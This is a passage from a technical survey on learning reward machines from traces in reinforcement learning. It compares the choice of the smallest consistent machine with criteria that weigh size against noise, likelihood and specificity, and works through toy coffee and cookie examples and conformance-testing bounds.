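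Suppose every cookie in the record happened to appear in the green room. A machine fitted to that record might have no state for a cookie in the blue room. When the agent first sees one there, the machine may still give the right reward for eating it, but the observation shows that the record was incomplete. Adding the new trace to the record enlarges one of the sets N(u, σ), which worsens the current machine's score. The agent switches only if it finds a machine that scores better, and it then learns its policy from scratch.

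The naive machine is ruled out because it has a high value on the objective being minimized. The trigger alone would not be enough to reject it, because the machine excludes so few labels that the agent would soon stop meeting unpredicted ones.

### Tests in three domains

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method in three domains with the same layout of rooms and hallway. Each action has a 5% chance of failing. Episodes in the cookie domain last 5,000 steps. In the symbol domain, a sign in one room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, and the agent must reach the matching symbol in the correct room. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. In the 2-keys domain, the agent must open two doors to reach a coffee. Each door needs its own key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places. A perfect machine they wrote by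 hand for this task has seven states.

They first compared four ways to search for a machine on 120 problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. Exact solvers did well on small records, but local search was better on large ones. Local search starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the best change to a single transition, and restarts when no change helps. It found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 problems. For a record of one million steps, it took less than 2.5 minutes on 62 processor cores.

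In the reinforcement learning experiments, machines could have up to ten states. One version of the agent gave the observation and machine state to a single neural network trained with double DQN, a deep-learning form of Q-learning. The other used a separate network for each machine state and shared experience between them, as in Q-learning for reward machines. Sharing is riskier here because something the agent sees in one machine state may be impossible in another. The agent used a step to update another state's network only if the resulting label was in that state's set of possible next labels. For example, finding a cookie in the green room did not update the network for the "no cookie" state.

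The baselines were double DQN, which took the last ten observations as input, and A3C, ACER and PPO, which summarized the history with a recurrent neural network. Ten observations are enough in principle, since the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps. All four baselines also received the labels. The comparison favoured them, because the plots show the median of 30 runs for the agents with learned machines but the best result at each point in training for the baselines, taken from 5 runs of double DQN and at least 30 of each of the others.

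The agents whose machines were learned by local search reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, the version with separate networks learned considerably better policies than the version with one network. The baselines beat random behaviour but made little progress in any domain. *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a shorter early paper, reports the same result for the baselines after 5 million steps.

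In another test in the 2019 paper, both versions used the handwritten seven-state machine. After a million training steps, the agent with separate networks completed a 2-keys episode in 83 steps and the agent with one network in 102. The single-network agent went in and out of an empty room many times before trying the other one, even though its machine state recorded that the keys were elsewhere.

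These results show that an agent can learn a machine that serves as a useful memory. None of the baselines used the smallest consistent machine, so the case against that machine depends on the hallway argument, which is convincing without an experiment.

### Separate machines for transitions and rewards

A single machine that predicts both observations and rewards combines two kinds of memory. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) separates them. Its example has a corridor, a room with a key, a locked room with a toilet and a room with a sofa. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it fetches the key, visits the toilet and then sits on the sofa. If it sits down too early, the episode ends with no reward.

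The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, for before and after the toilet. It gives the right rewards but doesn't record whether the agent has the key, and the agent in the corridor needs this information to predict whether the locked door will open. Wu and colleagues add a transition machine, a second automaton that reads the same labels but outputs the next observation instead of a reward. It also needs only two states here, with and without the key. The agent then acts on its observation and the states of both machines.

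Wu and colleagues look for the smallest transition machine and the smallest reward machine that each make correct predictions on every possible history. They infer the transition machine first and add its state to each observation before they infer the reward machine. This order can make the reward machine smaller. If the agent earned its reward on entering the locked room, for example, going up from the corridor would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward would seem to require memory. Once the observation included whether the agent has the key, a one-state reward machine would be enough.

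The test used a randomly generated 25 × 25 grid, where a seven-state transition machine determined which cells were passable and a three-state reward machine set the rewards.

| Method | Reward machine states, 1,000 traces | Reward machine states, 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Transition state attached to observations | 2 | 2 |
| Transition state left out | 218 | 15 |

The inferred transition machine had seven states in all four cases. One of the three states in the original reward machine was terminal, which may be why two states were enough to fit the traces. Like the method Xu and colleagues used, this one merges states, so some of the 218 states may come from a poor search rather than a need for memory. An ordinary Q-learning agent using the two inferred machines converged to the optimal policy.

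The method was also fast, taking 3.9 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid, while two earlier methods took about 5,500 and over 6,000 seconds. Wu and colleagues did not compare it with the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

So minimality can again be the criterion for the reward part, as long as something else supplies the rest of the memory. The guarantee holds only if the traces cover every state and transition of the target machine and contain evidence that distinguishes its states. The environment must also be deterministic, which excludes the cookie domain, where the cookie's location is random. Even then, the two machines together may hold more memory than the agent needs. If a switch in the corridor changed the colour of a lamp in another room, the transition machine would need states for the lamp, even if the lamp were irrelevant to the task.

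### Wrong about reward or short of memory

Despite the cookie example, choosing the smallest machine is defensible in the setting of JIRP's convergence theorem, where the agent sees enough to predict the effects of its actions. The coffee task meets this condition because carrying coffee does not change how the agent moves. A transition machine for this task would need only one state, so the agent needs memory only to predict reward.

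Extra states then bring no benefit. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent machine states have the same optimal q-values, so splitting a state in two only gives the agent a second table of the same q-values to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept this point in their 2019 paper, writing that looking for the smallest machine "makes sense for fully observable domains".

Learning a machine that predicts observations also requires a limit on its size. Without a cap on states, the machine could have a separate state for every recorded history. Almost every set N(u, σ) would then contain a single label, and the objective would be close to its minimum of zero, although the machine would have learned nothing general. With 1,000 steps in the cookie domain, raising the cap from five states to ten reduced the lowest average objective found by the search from 12.6 to 6.5. The perfect machine has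 only four states, so the reduction came from fitting chance patterns in the record. With a million steps, the same change reduced the objective only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7. In the 2-keys domain, where the handwritten perfect machine has seven states and so exceeds the lower cap, the change still reduced the objective by about 4% at a million steps. The cap therefore has to be large enough for the task and small enough for the length of the record, which makes it a crude way to balance size against fit.

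The one-state machines for coffee and cookies fail in different ways. The coffee machine gives the agent the wrong goal, an error that a counterexample can expose and more evidence about rewards can correct. The cookie machine is right about what earns a reward, so no trace will contradict it, but the agent lacks the memory to get the reward efficiently. The only symptom is a low return. The agent needs more memory, which need not be part of the reward machine. It could come from a transition machine or from a recurrent network, which Toro Icarte and colleagues think would combine well with their approach.

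The smaller cookie machine can describe the goal better than the larger one. Suppose that after training, the button starts to deliver two cookies, one to each room. The one-state machine correctly outputs 1 for eating each cookie. The four-state machine moves to "no cookie" after the agent eats the first. The agent never ate anything in that state during training, so the averaging rule sets the reward for eating there to 0. An agent that plans with this machine would leave the second cookie and go back to the button.

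## The case for weighing size against noise, likelihood and specificity

An agent can choose the smallest consistent machine only if some machine is consistent with its record, and the agent learns little from the choice unless the record includes failures as well as successes. Fluctuating rewards and faulty sensors can produce a record that no machine fits. If every recorded episode succeeded, a one-state machine that rewards everything fits perfectly. Researchers have proposed different criteria for these cases, and most of them still prefer small machines or limit their size.

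### Noisy rewards

Suppose a delivery in the coffee task gives a random reward between 0.9 and 1.1. The agent makes two deliveries, both with labels c, o, and receives 0.97 for the first and 1.04 for the second. Because the rewards differ for the same labels, no machine of any size is consistent with both traces. If no label sequence repeats, a machine can fit, but only with extra states that encode the noise.

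Corazza and colleagues replace each output of a reward machine with a probability distribution over a bounded interval and call the result a stochastic reward machine. Its transitions are still deterministic. The agent must know a tolerance ε, half the width of the widest interval, which might come from a sensor's specification. Their algorithm, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), looks for the smallest machine, by number of states, whose mean outputs all lie within ε of the observed rewards.

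In the example, ε is 0.1, and any mean between 0.94 and 1.07 fits the two deliveries. SRMI picks 1.005, the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards it has recorded for that machine state and label. When a new trace falls outside the tolerance, SRMI first tries to adjust only the outputs. If that fails, it searches for a new machine.

SRMI eventually settles on one set of states and transitions, by the same argument as for JIRP. Its output estimates then converge to the true means. This is enough for an optimal policy, because machines with the same mean rewards have the same optimal policies.

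The proof also assumes that noise doesn't hide real differences, meaning that any two reward distributions that fit inside a window of width 2ε have the same mean. The noisiest reward in the task determines ε, so this assumption can fail even for rewards that have no noise. Suppose delivering coffee earns a reward of exactly 1, but the agent can also deliver mail, which has its own label, for a random reward between 10 and 100. Then ε is 45, and a single output for o can cover both the 0 for an empty-handed office visit and the 1 for a delivery. The smallest acceptable machine has one state, outputs 0.5 for every office visit, and is consistent with every possible trace. The agent again walks to the office without coffee. The tolerance limits the damage, since no output is more than 45 from the true mean, and coffee matters little next to mail, which earns 55 on average.

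Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a baseline that replays each counterexample several times, averages the rewards and then fits an ordinary machine. They used two tasks, with ten runs per algorithm. One was the mining task, with random market prices. The other, Harvest, rewards an agent for planting, watering, harvesting and selling in that order, and the average payment depends on the crop's condition at harvest.

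JIRP ran out of time on both tasks, and in the mining task it was trying to fit larger and larger machines. The baseline, which used 20 replays per counterexample in the mining task, learned that task more slowly than SRMI. In Harvest it needed only five replays, but it got stuck collecting them because the same sequence of events so rarely recurred. SRMI learned an optimal policy in both tasks. Since all three algorithms look for small machines, the experiments support no longer requiring an exact fit, but they don't support giving up the preference for few states.

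### Noisy labels

A tolerance for rewards doesn't help if the labels are wrong. If a sensor misses the coffee pickup, the agent records a delivery as the single label o with reward 1. This contradicts a correct record of a visit without coffee, which has the same label but reward 0.

Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt. Parac and colleagues describe a 108-cell office with two coffee cells and a sensor that is 99% accurate both when coffee is present and when it is absent. Because most cells have no coffee, false alarms are common relative to real detections. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has reached coffee is only about 65%.

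Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy trace and gives more weight to sequences that come up often. It also adds examples generated from the previous machine, because the agent's own traces may lack variety. Each example has a penalty, and Prob-IRM chooses the machine with the lowest sum of its length and the penalties for examples it doesn't explain. Length is measured by the parts of the machine's rules, not by its states. Prob-IRM can't search size by size as JIRP does, since the search could always stop at a small machine by ignoring the examples that don't fit. Instead, it allows up to ten states from the start and uses the total score to choose among machines of different sizes.

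As a small example of the score, suppose the episode ends at the first delivery, and each transition between states adds 2 to the length and each condition on a transition adds 1. The three examples are c then o with a reward (penalty 20), o alone without a reward (penalty 8), and o alone with a reward because the sensor missed the coffee (penalty 4). A machine that never gives a reward has length 0. A machine that rewards any office visit needs one transition with one condition, so its length is 3. A machine that requires coffee first needs two such transitions, so its length is 6.

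| Machine | Length | Penalties | Score | Score with penalties halved | Score with penalties cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewards | 0 | 20 + 4 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Rewards any office visit | 3 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Requires coffee first | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |

With the original penalties, the correct machine scores best when the sensor error is treated as noise. If the penalties are halved, the familiar proxy scores best. If they are cut to a tenth, a machine that explains none of the observed rewards scores best.

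Parac and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the total penalty in a task that requires both coffee and mail. Totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals worked better but gave more variable results. Their default was 3,200, and the solver consistently finished within an hour at that setting.

The main experiments add noise to the sensor for the first event each task requires, except in the task that needs both coffee and mail, where both sensors are noisy. Three tasks take place in the office and three in WaterWorld, where the agent floats among moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. Confidence in the table is the probability that a sensor's report is correct. The last column shows results for ISA, an earlier method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that looks for a smallest machine fitting every example.

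| Task | Prob-IRM, confidence 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | ISA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved | solved | solved | much worse than without noise |
| Coffee and mail | solved | solved | solved | worse than on coffee alone |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | solved | solved | worse, owing to one hard set of maps | did not converge |
| Red, green, blue | solved | solved | solved | much worse than without noise |
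| Red before green, blue at any time | solved | solved | solved | worse than without noise |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | solved | solved | solved | failed, even without noise |

Prob-IRM's agent usually ended up performing nearly as well as one with a correct handwritten machine, but took longer to get there. Without noise, ISA did well on every task except the last, where a large batch of new examples made its solver run out of time. This is one of the few comparisons between choosing an exact smallest machine and using a different criterion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion, because ISA's agent also tracked a single machine state from the raw sensor reports, while Prob-IRM's kept a probability for each state.

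Longer tasks are harder because the chance of recording a success without sensor errors falls exponentially with the number of events. At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and far worse with five.

When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors in the coffee task noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct, handwritten one. At each step, an agent with the handwritten machine assigned slightly more probability to having already finished, and that probability could build up until the episode ended early. The learned machine's structure slowed the build-up. When labels are unreliable, an agent may therefore do better with a machine that describes the task less accurately.

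### Successful examples only

Sometimes the record contains no failures. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting failures could injure people. The automata they learn accept or reject a whole sequence, which one can read as a reward of 1 or 0 at its end.

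The smallest automaton that accepts every successful example has one state and accepts every sequence. The automaton that accepts the fewest sequences is too strict, because it accepts only the recorded examples. Following a 2018 proposal by Avellaneda and Petrenko, Roy and colleagues combine the preferences for few states and few accepted sequences. They set a maximum number of states, n, and look for an automaton within that limit that accepts all the examples. No other automaton that meets these conditions may accept a strict subset of the sequences the chosen automaton accepts.

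Their algorithm starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything. It then uses a satisfiability solver to find an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the examples but a strictly smaller set than the previous automaton. It repeats this step until no such automaton exists. The process always ends because there are finitely many automata of each size.

Suppose the successful coffee traces are (c, o), (c, c, o) and (o, c, o). The true rule accepts exactly the sequences that end in c, o, and an automaton for it needs three states. With n = 2, one incorrect solution accepts every sequence that contains a c, and another accepts every sequence that ends in an odd number of consecutive office visits. Neither set of accepted sequences contains the other, so the criterion ranks neither solution above the other.

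Raising n to 3 allows the true rule, but the criterion still rejects it because a three-state automaton that ignores the first coffee after each delivery also accepts all three traces and has a strictly smaller accepted set. Adding the successful trace c, o, c, o would rule out that automaton.

Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, count accepted sequences instead of comparing sets. They choose the automaton that accepts the fewest sequences of length up to 2n − 2. If two automata with at most n states accept different sets, they differ on at least one sequence within that length. An automaton that accepts a strict subset of what another accepts therefore has a lower count, so no candidate accepts a strict subset of what the chosen automaton accepts.

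Counting also breaks many ties, but the rule it selects is not necessarily the true one. With n = 2, the relevant sequences have at most two labels. The rule "contains a c" accepts four of them (c, cc, co and oc), while the rule about odd runs of office visits accepts only o and co. Counting therefore selects the second rule, which rewards an agent for entering the office empty-handed.

The main advantage of counting is computational, because a binary search over counts needs only polynomially many solver calls, while the best known limit for the method of Roy and colleagues grows exponentially with n. Bordais and Neider also prove that deciding whether some suitable automaton has a count of at most k is NP-complete. On their test data, however, the older method took at most about 20 steps and was much faster than their implementation of counting. Using low counts to find a better starting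 automaton for the older method did help, with large savings on three of the ten slowest samples.

These tests measured speed, not whether the learned automata were correct. Roy and colleagues give some evidence on accuracy from a related method that learns formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "a is always followed by b". They generated 10,000 successful sequences from each of 12 known formulas. The learned formula was at least as strict as the true one in five cases, and in the other seven it accepted some sequence that the true formula rejects. To save time, they had compared formulas only on short sequences, so the method no longer guaranteed that no stricter alternative existed.

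Better algorithms can't remove the underlying difficulty. Gold showed in 1967 that no method can identify every automaton in the limit from successful examples alone. If an agent settles on a rule that is too permissive, no successful example will contradict it.

### Demonstrations without rewards

A demonstration is a recording of someone attempting a task. It includes no rewards, and the attempt may have failed. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, judge a candidate rule by how probable it makes the recordings. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the rule and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. Many patterns of behaviour have success rate p. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no further assumptions about the demonstrator. Under it, the probability of a demonstration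 is its probability under random actions, multiplied by

- p/q if the demonstration satisfies the rule;
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Suppose random wandering reaches the office in half of all episodes and delivers coffee in a tenth of them. Five demonstrations all show a coffee delivery, and we take p to be 1. The rule "anything counts as success" has q = 1 and leaves the probability of the demonstrations unchanged. "Enter the office" multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32, and "deliver coffee" by 10⁵ = 100,000. The success rate of random behaviour replaces recorded failures as evidence here, because it shows that the demonstrators achieved something unlikely to happen by chance.

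The method also tolerates mistakes. If one of the five demonstrators forgets the coffee, we can estimate p for the coffee rule as 0.8. The rule's factor becomes 8⁴ × 0.2/0.9, or about 910, which is still far above the 32 for entering the office. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also require p to be at least q, because their approximate score would otherwise be the same for a rule and its opposite.

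On its own, this likelihood favours rules that are too specific. Random actions almost never reproduce one of the five recorded routes exactly, so a rule that requires following one of them scores higher than every sensible alternative. The 2017 method avoids this only if its candidate rules don't include such a rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, add a preference for small automata. Their method, DISS, looks for a low value of

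size + θ × surprise.

Size is the length of a binary description of the automaton, and surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations. The weight θ sets how much the demonstrations count. DISS calculates the probability with a refined model in which the demonstrator can't foresee chance events such as a gust of wind, but the simpler formula still shows the trade-off. In the table below, the sizes are invented, θ is 1, and the five demonstrations follow five different routes. The fourth column shows how much each rule reduces surprise compared with random behaviour.

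| Rule | q | Size | Reduction in surprise | Size minus reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything counts | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Enter the office | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.1 | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow one of the five routes | 1 in 200,000 | 250 | 61 | 189 |

Minimizing size alone would select the most permissive rule, while maximizing likelihood alone would select the most specific one. Combining the two criteria selects the coffee rule. With only one demonstration, the first three totals would be 2, 5.3 and 9.7, and the permissive rule would be selected.

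There are too many automata to score them all, so DISS uses surprising behaviour to guide its search. Its test world is an 8 × 8 grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. In one demonstration, the agent slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. The detour is surprising if the task is just to avoid lava and recharge, because a more direct route was available. DISS therefore provisionally labels the direct route a failure and adds it to a list of labelled examples, which supplies the failures missing from the demonstrations. It then uses an ordinary search for small automata to sample one consistent with the list, and repeats the process, occasionally going back to an earlier good candidate.

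In one experiment, DISS started with the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava, and its only demonstration was the unfinished one with the detour. It found a well-scoring automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the other experiment, it had two complete demonstrations and no prior information about the task, and its score improved sharply at about the fifteenth iteration. Both times, it learned that the agent must dry off between entering water and recharging. It also found better-scoring automata much sooner than a search that tried automata in order of size.

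The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly on what may happen after the agent reaches a recharging tile. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that the grid's layout and the 15-step planning horizon made many of these automata indistinguishable. Only prior knowledge can distinguish two tasks that require nearly the same behaviour in the demonstrator's surroundings.

### Who sets the weights

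Each of these methods requires choosing at least one number, and the choice can determine the result. In the table for DISS, lowering θ to 0.5 makes "anything counts" the best rule, while raising it to 10 favours the list of recorded routes. Choosing the smallest consistent machine requires no such number, which is an advantage when the record is clean and includes failures.

One reply is that requiring an exact fit still means choosing a setting, namely a tolerance of zero in SRMI or infinite penalties in Prob-IRM. Parac and colleagues note that infinite penalties turn their method back into ISA, which provably converges when the labels are correct. Their experiments show that this setting works badly when the labels are noisy.

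Some of the numbers can also come from outside the method, such as a sensor's error range stated by its manufacturer. Others don't need fine tuning. Parac and colleagues chose their settings on the coffee task and used them unchanged on the other five. In the DISS experiments, two ways of setting the number for how reliably the demonstrator succeeds gave nearly identical results.

More data can compensate for a poor choice of θ. Each demonstration adds to the surprise term but leaves the size of a rule such as "deliver coffee" unchanged. With θ at 0.5, ten demonstrations are enough for the coffee rule to be selected again.

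More data doesn't always lead Prob-IRM to the correct machine, because it divides a fixed total penalty among the examples according to their relative frequency. Parac and colleagues describe a task that the agent can complete by visiting either A or B. The total penalty is 10, and each transition adds 6 to a machine's score. If the agent visits A and B equally often, a machine that rewards only A scores 6 + 5 = 11, which is lower than the correct machine's 12. More visits in the same proportion don't change these scores. If the proportions shift back and forth, the agent can alternate between a machine for A and a machine for B forever, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because each switch takes more new traces than the last, reaching about 500 million by the hundredth machine.

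If all the examples are successes, more data can correct a size limit that is too high but not one that is too low. New successes rule out automata that are too specific, such as the one that ignored the first coffee after a delivery, but they can't rule out the two-state automaton that accepts any sequence containing a c, because every delivery contains one. So when successful examples are plentiful, it is safer to set the limit too high than too low.

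## How many reward machines the traces leave open

If the record is clean and includes failures, an agent can require an exact fit and choose the smallest consistent machine without setting any weights. A tree that stores the whole sample would also fit, but Merrill (2021) notes in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that it will not generalize to new strings. Merrill describes the search for the smallest automaton as a hope that lower complexity will generalize better. The coffee task has few enough small machines that we can count them and see when smaller machines do generalize better.

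### Counting machines in the coffee task

With rewards of 0 or 1 and v₀ as the start state, the coffee task has 4 one-state machines and 256 two-state machines. Of the 256, 112 behave like one-state machines because they never leave v₀ or because both states give the same rewards. The other 144 all behave differently from one another.

Below, coo → 010 stands for the trace with labels c, o, o and rewards 0, 1, 0. The agent collects five traces, one at a time.

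| Trace added | What it establishes | Smallest size | Machines of that size that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| co → 01 | Coffee earns 0 and the office earns 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o → 0 | The office sometimes earns 0, and coffee leads from v₀ to v₁ | 2 | 16 |
| oo → 00 | An unrewarded office visit leads back to v₀ | 2 | 8 |
| coo → 010 | A delivery leads from v₁ to v₀ | 2 | 4 |
| cco → 001 | A second coffee earns 0 and leads back to v₁ | 2 | 1 |

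The first two traces are familiar from joint inference. The trace co → 01 leaves only the proxy that always gives a reward at the office. Adding o → 0 rules out that proxy, so the machine needs a second state.

A two-state machine has a next state and a reward for each combination of state and label, which makes eight entries. These two traces fix four of them, and the other four can each take two values, which gives the 2⁴ = 16 machines. No two of these machines behave alike, because each can reach both states and the states give different rewards for o (0 in v₀ and 1 in v₁).

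That difference between the states also makes the remaining traces informative. In oo → 00, the second o earns a reward of 0. Only v₀ gives 0 for o, so the first o led back to v₀. This fixes one entry and halves the count. The trace coo → 010 shows in the same way that the machine returns to v₀ after a delivery, which halves the count again. The trace cco → 001 fixes both the reward for a second coffee and the state it leads to, so the count drops from four to one.

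The machine that remains is the true one. If the agent considers only machines with at most two states, traces of no more than three labels each are together enough to determine the reward at every step of a sequence of a thousand labels. A single episode with labels o, o, c, c, o, o and rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 would also have been enough, because it fits only one machine with at most two states.

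### Two of the sixteen rivals

Before the last three traces arrive, the agent might adopt any of the sixteen machines. The following two each differ from the true machine in one entry.

In one of these machines, getting a second coffee earns a reward of 1. Suppose the agent stands on the coffee cell with coffee in hand, a delivery takes three moves, and the return trip takes three more. With γ = 0.9, delivering coffee repeatedly has a value of about 1.7. According to this machine, stepping off the coffee cell and back on would earn 1 every two moves, for a value of about 4.7. The agent therefore stays near the coffee cell and never goes to the office.

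In the other machine, an office visit without coffee leads to v₁, as if the agent had picked up coffee there. The agent then expects a reward on every second visit to the office. Under this machine, it could earn the next reward after a delivery by leaving and re-entering twice, which takes four moves, while fetching another coffee takes six. So it goes in and out of the office and receives no reward.

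Both agents competently pursue the wrong goal, and the traces gave no reason to prefer the true machine over either of theirs. Both would soon discover the error, because each plan leads directly to a point where the expected reward doesn't arrive. The error is harder to discover in a third rival machine, in which a second coffee cancels the first. An agent with this machine fetches and delivers one coffee at a time, which is optimal, so it would discover the mistake only if it accidentally stepped on the coffee cell twice.

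### What the limit on size contributes

The five traces do not determine the rule on their own. If we allow a third state, another 64 rules fit them, each needing exactly three states. One of the 64 rewards only the first delivery in an episode. Its states stand for empty hands, carrying coffee and finished, and it first differs from the true machine at the end of c, o, c, o. If the environment worked this way, the agent would have recorded the same five traces, chosen the same two-state machine and been wrong. The smallest machine is right in the coffee task because the true rule has two states.

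Engineers meet the same problem in conformance testing, where they check whether a black box behaves like a given machine. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) explains that, in general, no finite set of tests can expose every wrong machine. However long the tests are, some machine behaves correctly for that long and then does something else. A finite set is enough if the black box is known to have at most k states more than the hypothesis. One way to build such a set is the W-method:

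1. For each state of the hypothesis, take a sequence that reaches it.
2. Extend it with every sequence of up to k + 1 labels, including the empty one.
3. End with sequences that tell the hypothesis's states apart.

For the true coffee machine, the empty sequence reaches v₀, c reaches v₁, and o distinguishes the two states. With k = 0, the W-method produces o, co, oo, coo and cco, the same five traces as in the table. With k = 1, it produces eleven sequences of up to four labels, which would detect any of the 64 larger rules. Each additional state the agent wants to guard against multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of labels, so guarding against much larger rules soon requires many tests.

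### A rule with a third state

Suppose the office also has a potted plant with its own label, p. If the agent bumps into the plant, it earns 0 for the rest of the episode, whatever it does. The true machine then needs a third state, v₂, which it enters from any other state when p occurs and never leaves.

If the agent has the five coffee traces but has never touched the plant, two states still suffice. The traces fix everything about c and o, but leave open the reward and the next state for p in both v₀ and v₁. There are four options in each state, so 4 × 4 = 16 machines tie, and the true machine is not among them.

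All sixteen machines give the wrong reward for the sequence p, c, o. After p, the machine is in v₀ or v₁. Coffee leads to v₁ from either state, and o in v₁ gives a reward of 1, whereas the environment gives 0. The machines differ in their transitions and rewards for p. Twelve give a reward of 1 for touching the plant in at least one state, so an agent with one of these might seek it out. In the simplest of the other four, p leaves the state unchanged, and an agent with that machine would walk through the plant whenever it was in the way.

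The single trace pco → 000 rules out all sixteen. It also shows that two states are not enough, as we can see using the concept of apartness in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024). Two points in the recorded traces are apart if the same continuation produced different outputs after each, so a machine that fits the traces must be in different states at those points. The relevant points here are the start of an episode, the point after c and the point after p.

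| Points compared | Continuation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Start and after c | o | 0 and 1 |
| Start and after p | c, o | 0, 1 and 0, 0 |
| After c and after p | c, o | 0, 1 and 0, 0 |

Every pair is apart, so any consistent machine has at least three states.

Two points that are not apart may still belong to different states of the true machine, because the record may not yet contain the evidence that separates them. Because the agent prefers machines with few states, it merges such points where it can. This merging let it generalize correctly from a few coffee traces, but also led it to treat an episode with a broken plant as an ordinary one.

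The new trace leaves many more machines tied than before. There are 30 ways to fill in the entries for c and o in a three-state machine, and 36 ways to handle p when the agent is carrying coffee or has already hit the plant. This gives 30 × 36 = 1,080 three-state machines, all of which behave differently. In one of them, the plant spoils only the next coffee, so an agent that hit it would fetch coffee twice.

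Six more traces are enough to identify the true machine: oco → 001, coco → 0101, and pcco, poco, ppco and cpco, whose rewards are all 0. All six end in co, the shortest continuation that distinguishes empty hands from a spoiled episode.

### Why a machine with too few states must be wrong

The plant example is an instance of a general result. Suppose the true machine has n states and the smallest machine consistent with the sample has k states, with k < n. The smaller machine must give a wrong reward on some label sequence, because the true machine is by definition the smallest one that is right on all of them. At least one such sequence has at most n + k + 1 labels.

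The bound follows from a step in the convergence proof of Xu and colleagues. This step turns each reward machine into an automaton that reads pairs of labels and rewards, with one extra state for sequences that contain a wrong reward.

Here the two automata have n + 1 and k + 1 states, and they accept different sets of sequences, since the reward machines differ somewhere. By the same textbook theorem as in that proof, they differ on a sequence whose length is at most the sum of their state counts minus 1, which is

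(n + 1) + (k + 1) − 1 = n + k + 1.

One automaton accepts that sequence and the other rejects it, so one reward machine outputs the rewards in it and the other doesn't.

In the plant example, n is 3 and k is 2, so the bound is six labels, while the sequence p, c, o has three. Working with the reward machines directly lowers the bound to n + k − 1. We combine the states of both machines and group those that give the same rewards on all sequences of up to one label, then up to two labels, and so on. The process ends when a round splits no group, and n + k states allow at most n + k − 1 splits.

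The result guarantees that a short refutation exists, but not that the agent will come across it. With three labels there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences of length six, and the environment may make the informative ones rare or impossible. For example, if the plant is behind glass, the agent can't reach it, so the error about p, c, o does no harm in that environment.

### Too few states, a tie, or a unique correct machine

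A growing sample can put the agent in three situations, which the plant example goes through in order.

| Sample | Smallest size | Machines tied | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five coffee traces | 2 | 16 | Too few states |
| With pco → 000 | 3 | 1,080 | Tie at the right size |
| With six more traces | 3 | 1 | Unique correct machine |

If the smallest machines that fit the traces have fewer states than the true machine, each is wrong on some sequence, whichever one the agent picks. If they have the right number of states, the true machine is among them, because it fits every trace. Several machines may tie at that size, and all but the true one are wrong, but if only one fits, it must be the true machine. More traces never reduce the smallest size and, once the size is right, can only eliminate wrong candidates, so the agent cannot go from the right size back to too few states, or from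 a unique machine back to a tie at that size.

The agent doesn't know n, so it can't tell which situation it is in. Counting the smallest machines that fit doesn't help. After the single trace co → 01, there is exactly one, and it is the proxy that rewards every office visit. The agent also can't assume a prediction is right even if all the tied machines share it. In the plant example, all sixteen machines give a reward of 1 at the end of p, c, o.

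Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, distinguish minimal machines from smallest ones. A machine is minimal if no machine with the same behaviour has fewer states, and smallest if no machine consistent with the traces has fewer states. The true machine is always minimal, but it is a smallest consistent machine only once the traces rule out every machine with fewer than n states. When a proof or program returns a "minimal consistent" machine, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, that machine is a smallest one.

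### Characteristic samples

A sample that contains enough information to identify the target is called a characteristic sample. The standard guarantee that such samples exist is for RPNI, the state-merging algorithm that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* reports that for every rule a finite automaton can express, there is a sample from which RPNI recovers the rule's minimal automaton, and that the size of this sample is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

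Angluin and Fisman (2024), in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages*, define a characteristic sample relative to a learning algorithm. The algorithm must return the right answer from the sample and from any larger set of correct data that contains it, so more experience can't lead it away from the right machine.

Giantamidis and Tripakis give explicit conditions for Moore machines, which attach outputs to states instead of transitions. The same idea works for reward machines. Start with the shortest label sequence that reaches each state of the true machine. The sample must then

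- include every extension of those sequences by one label, so that every transition appears;
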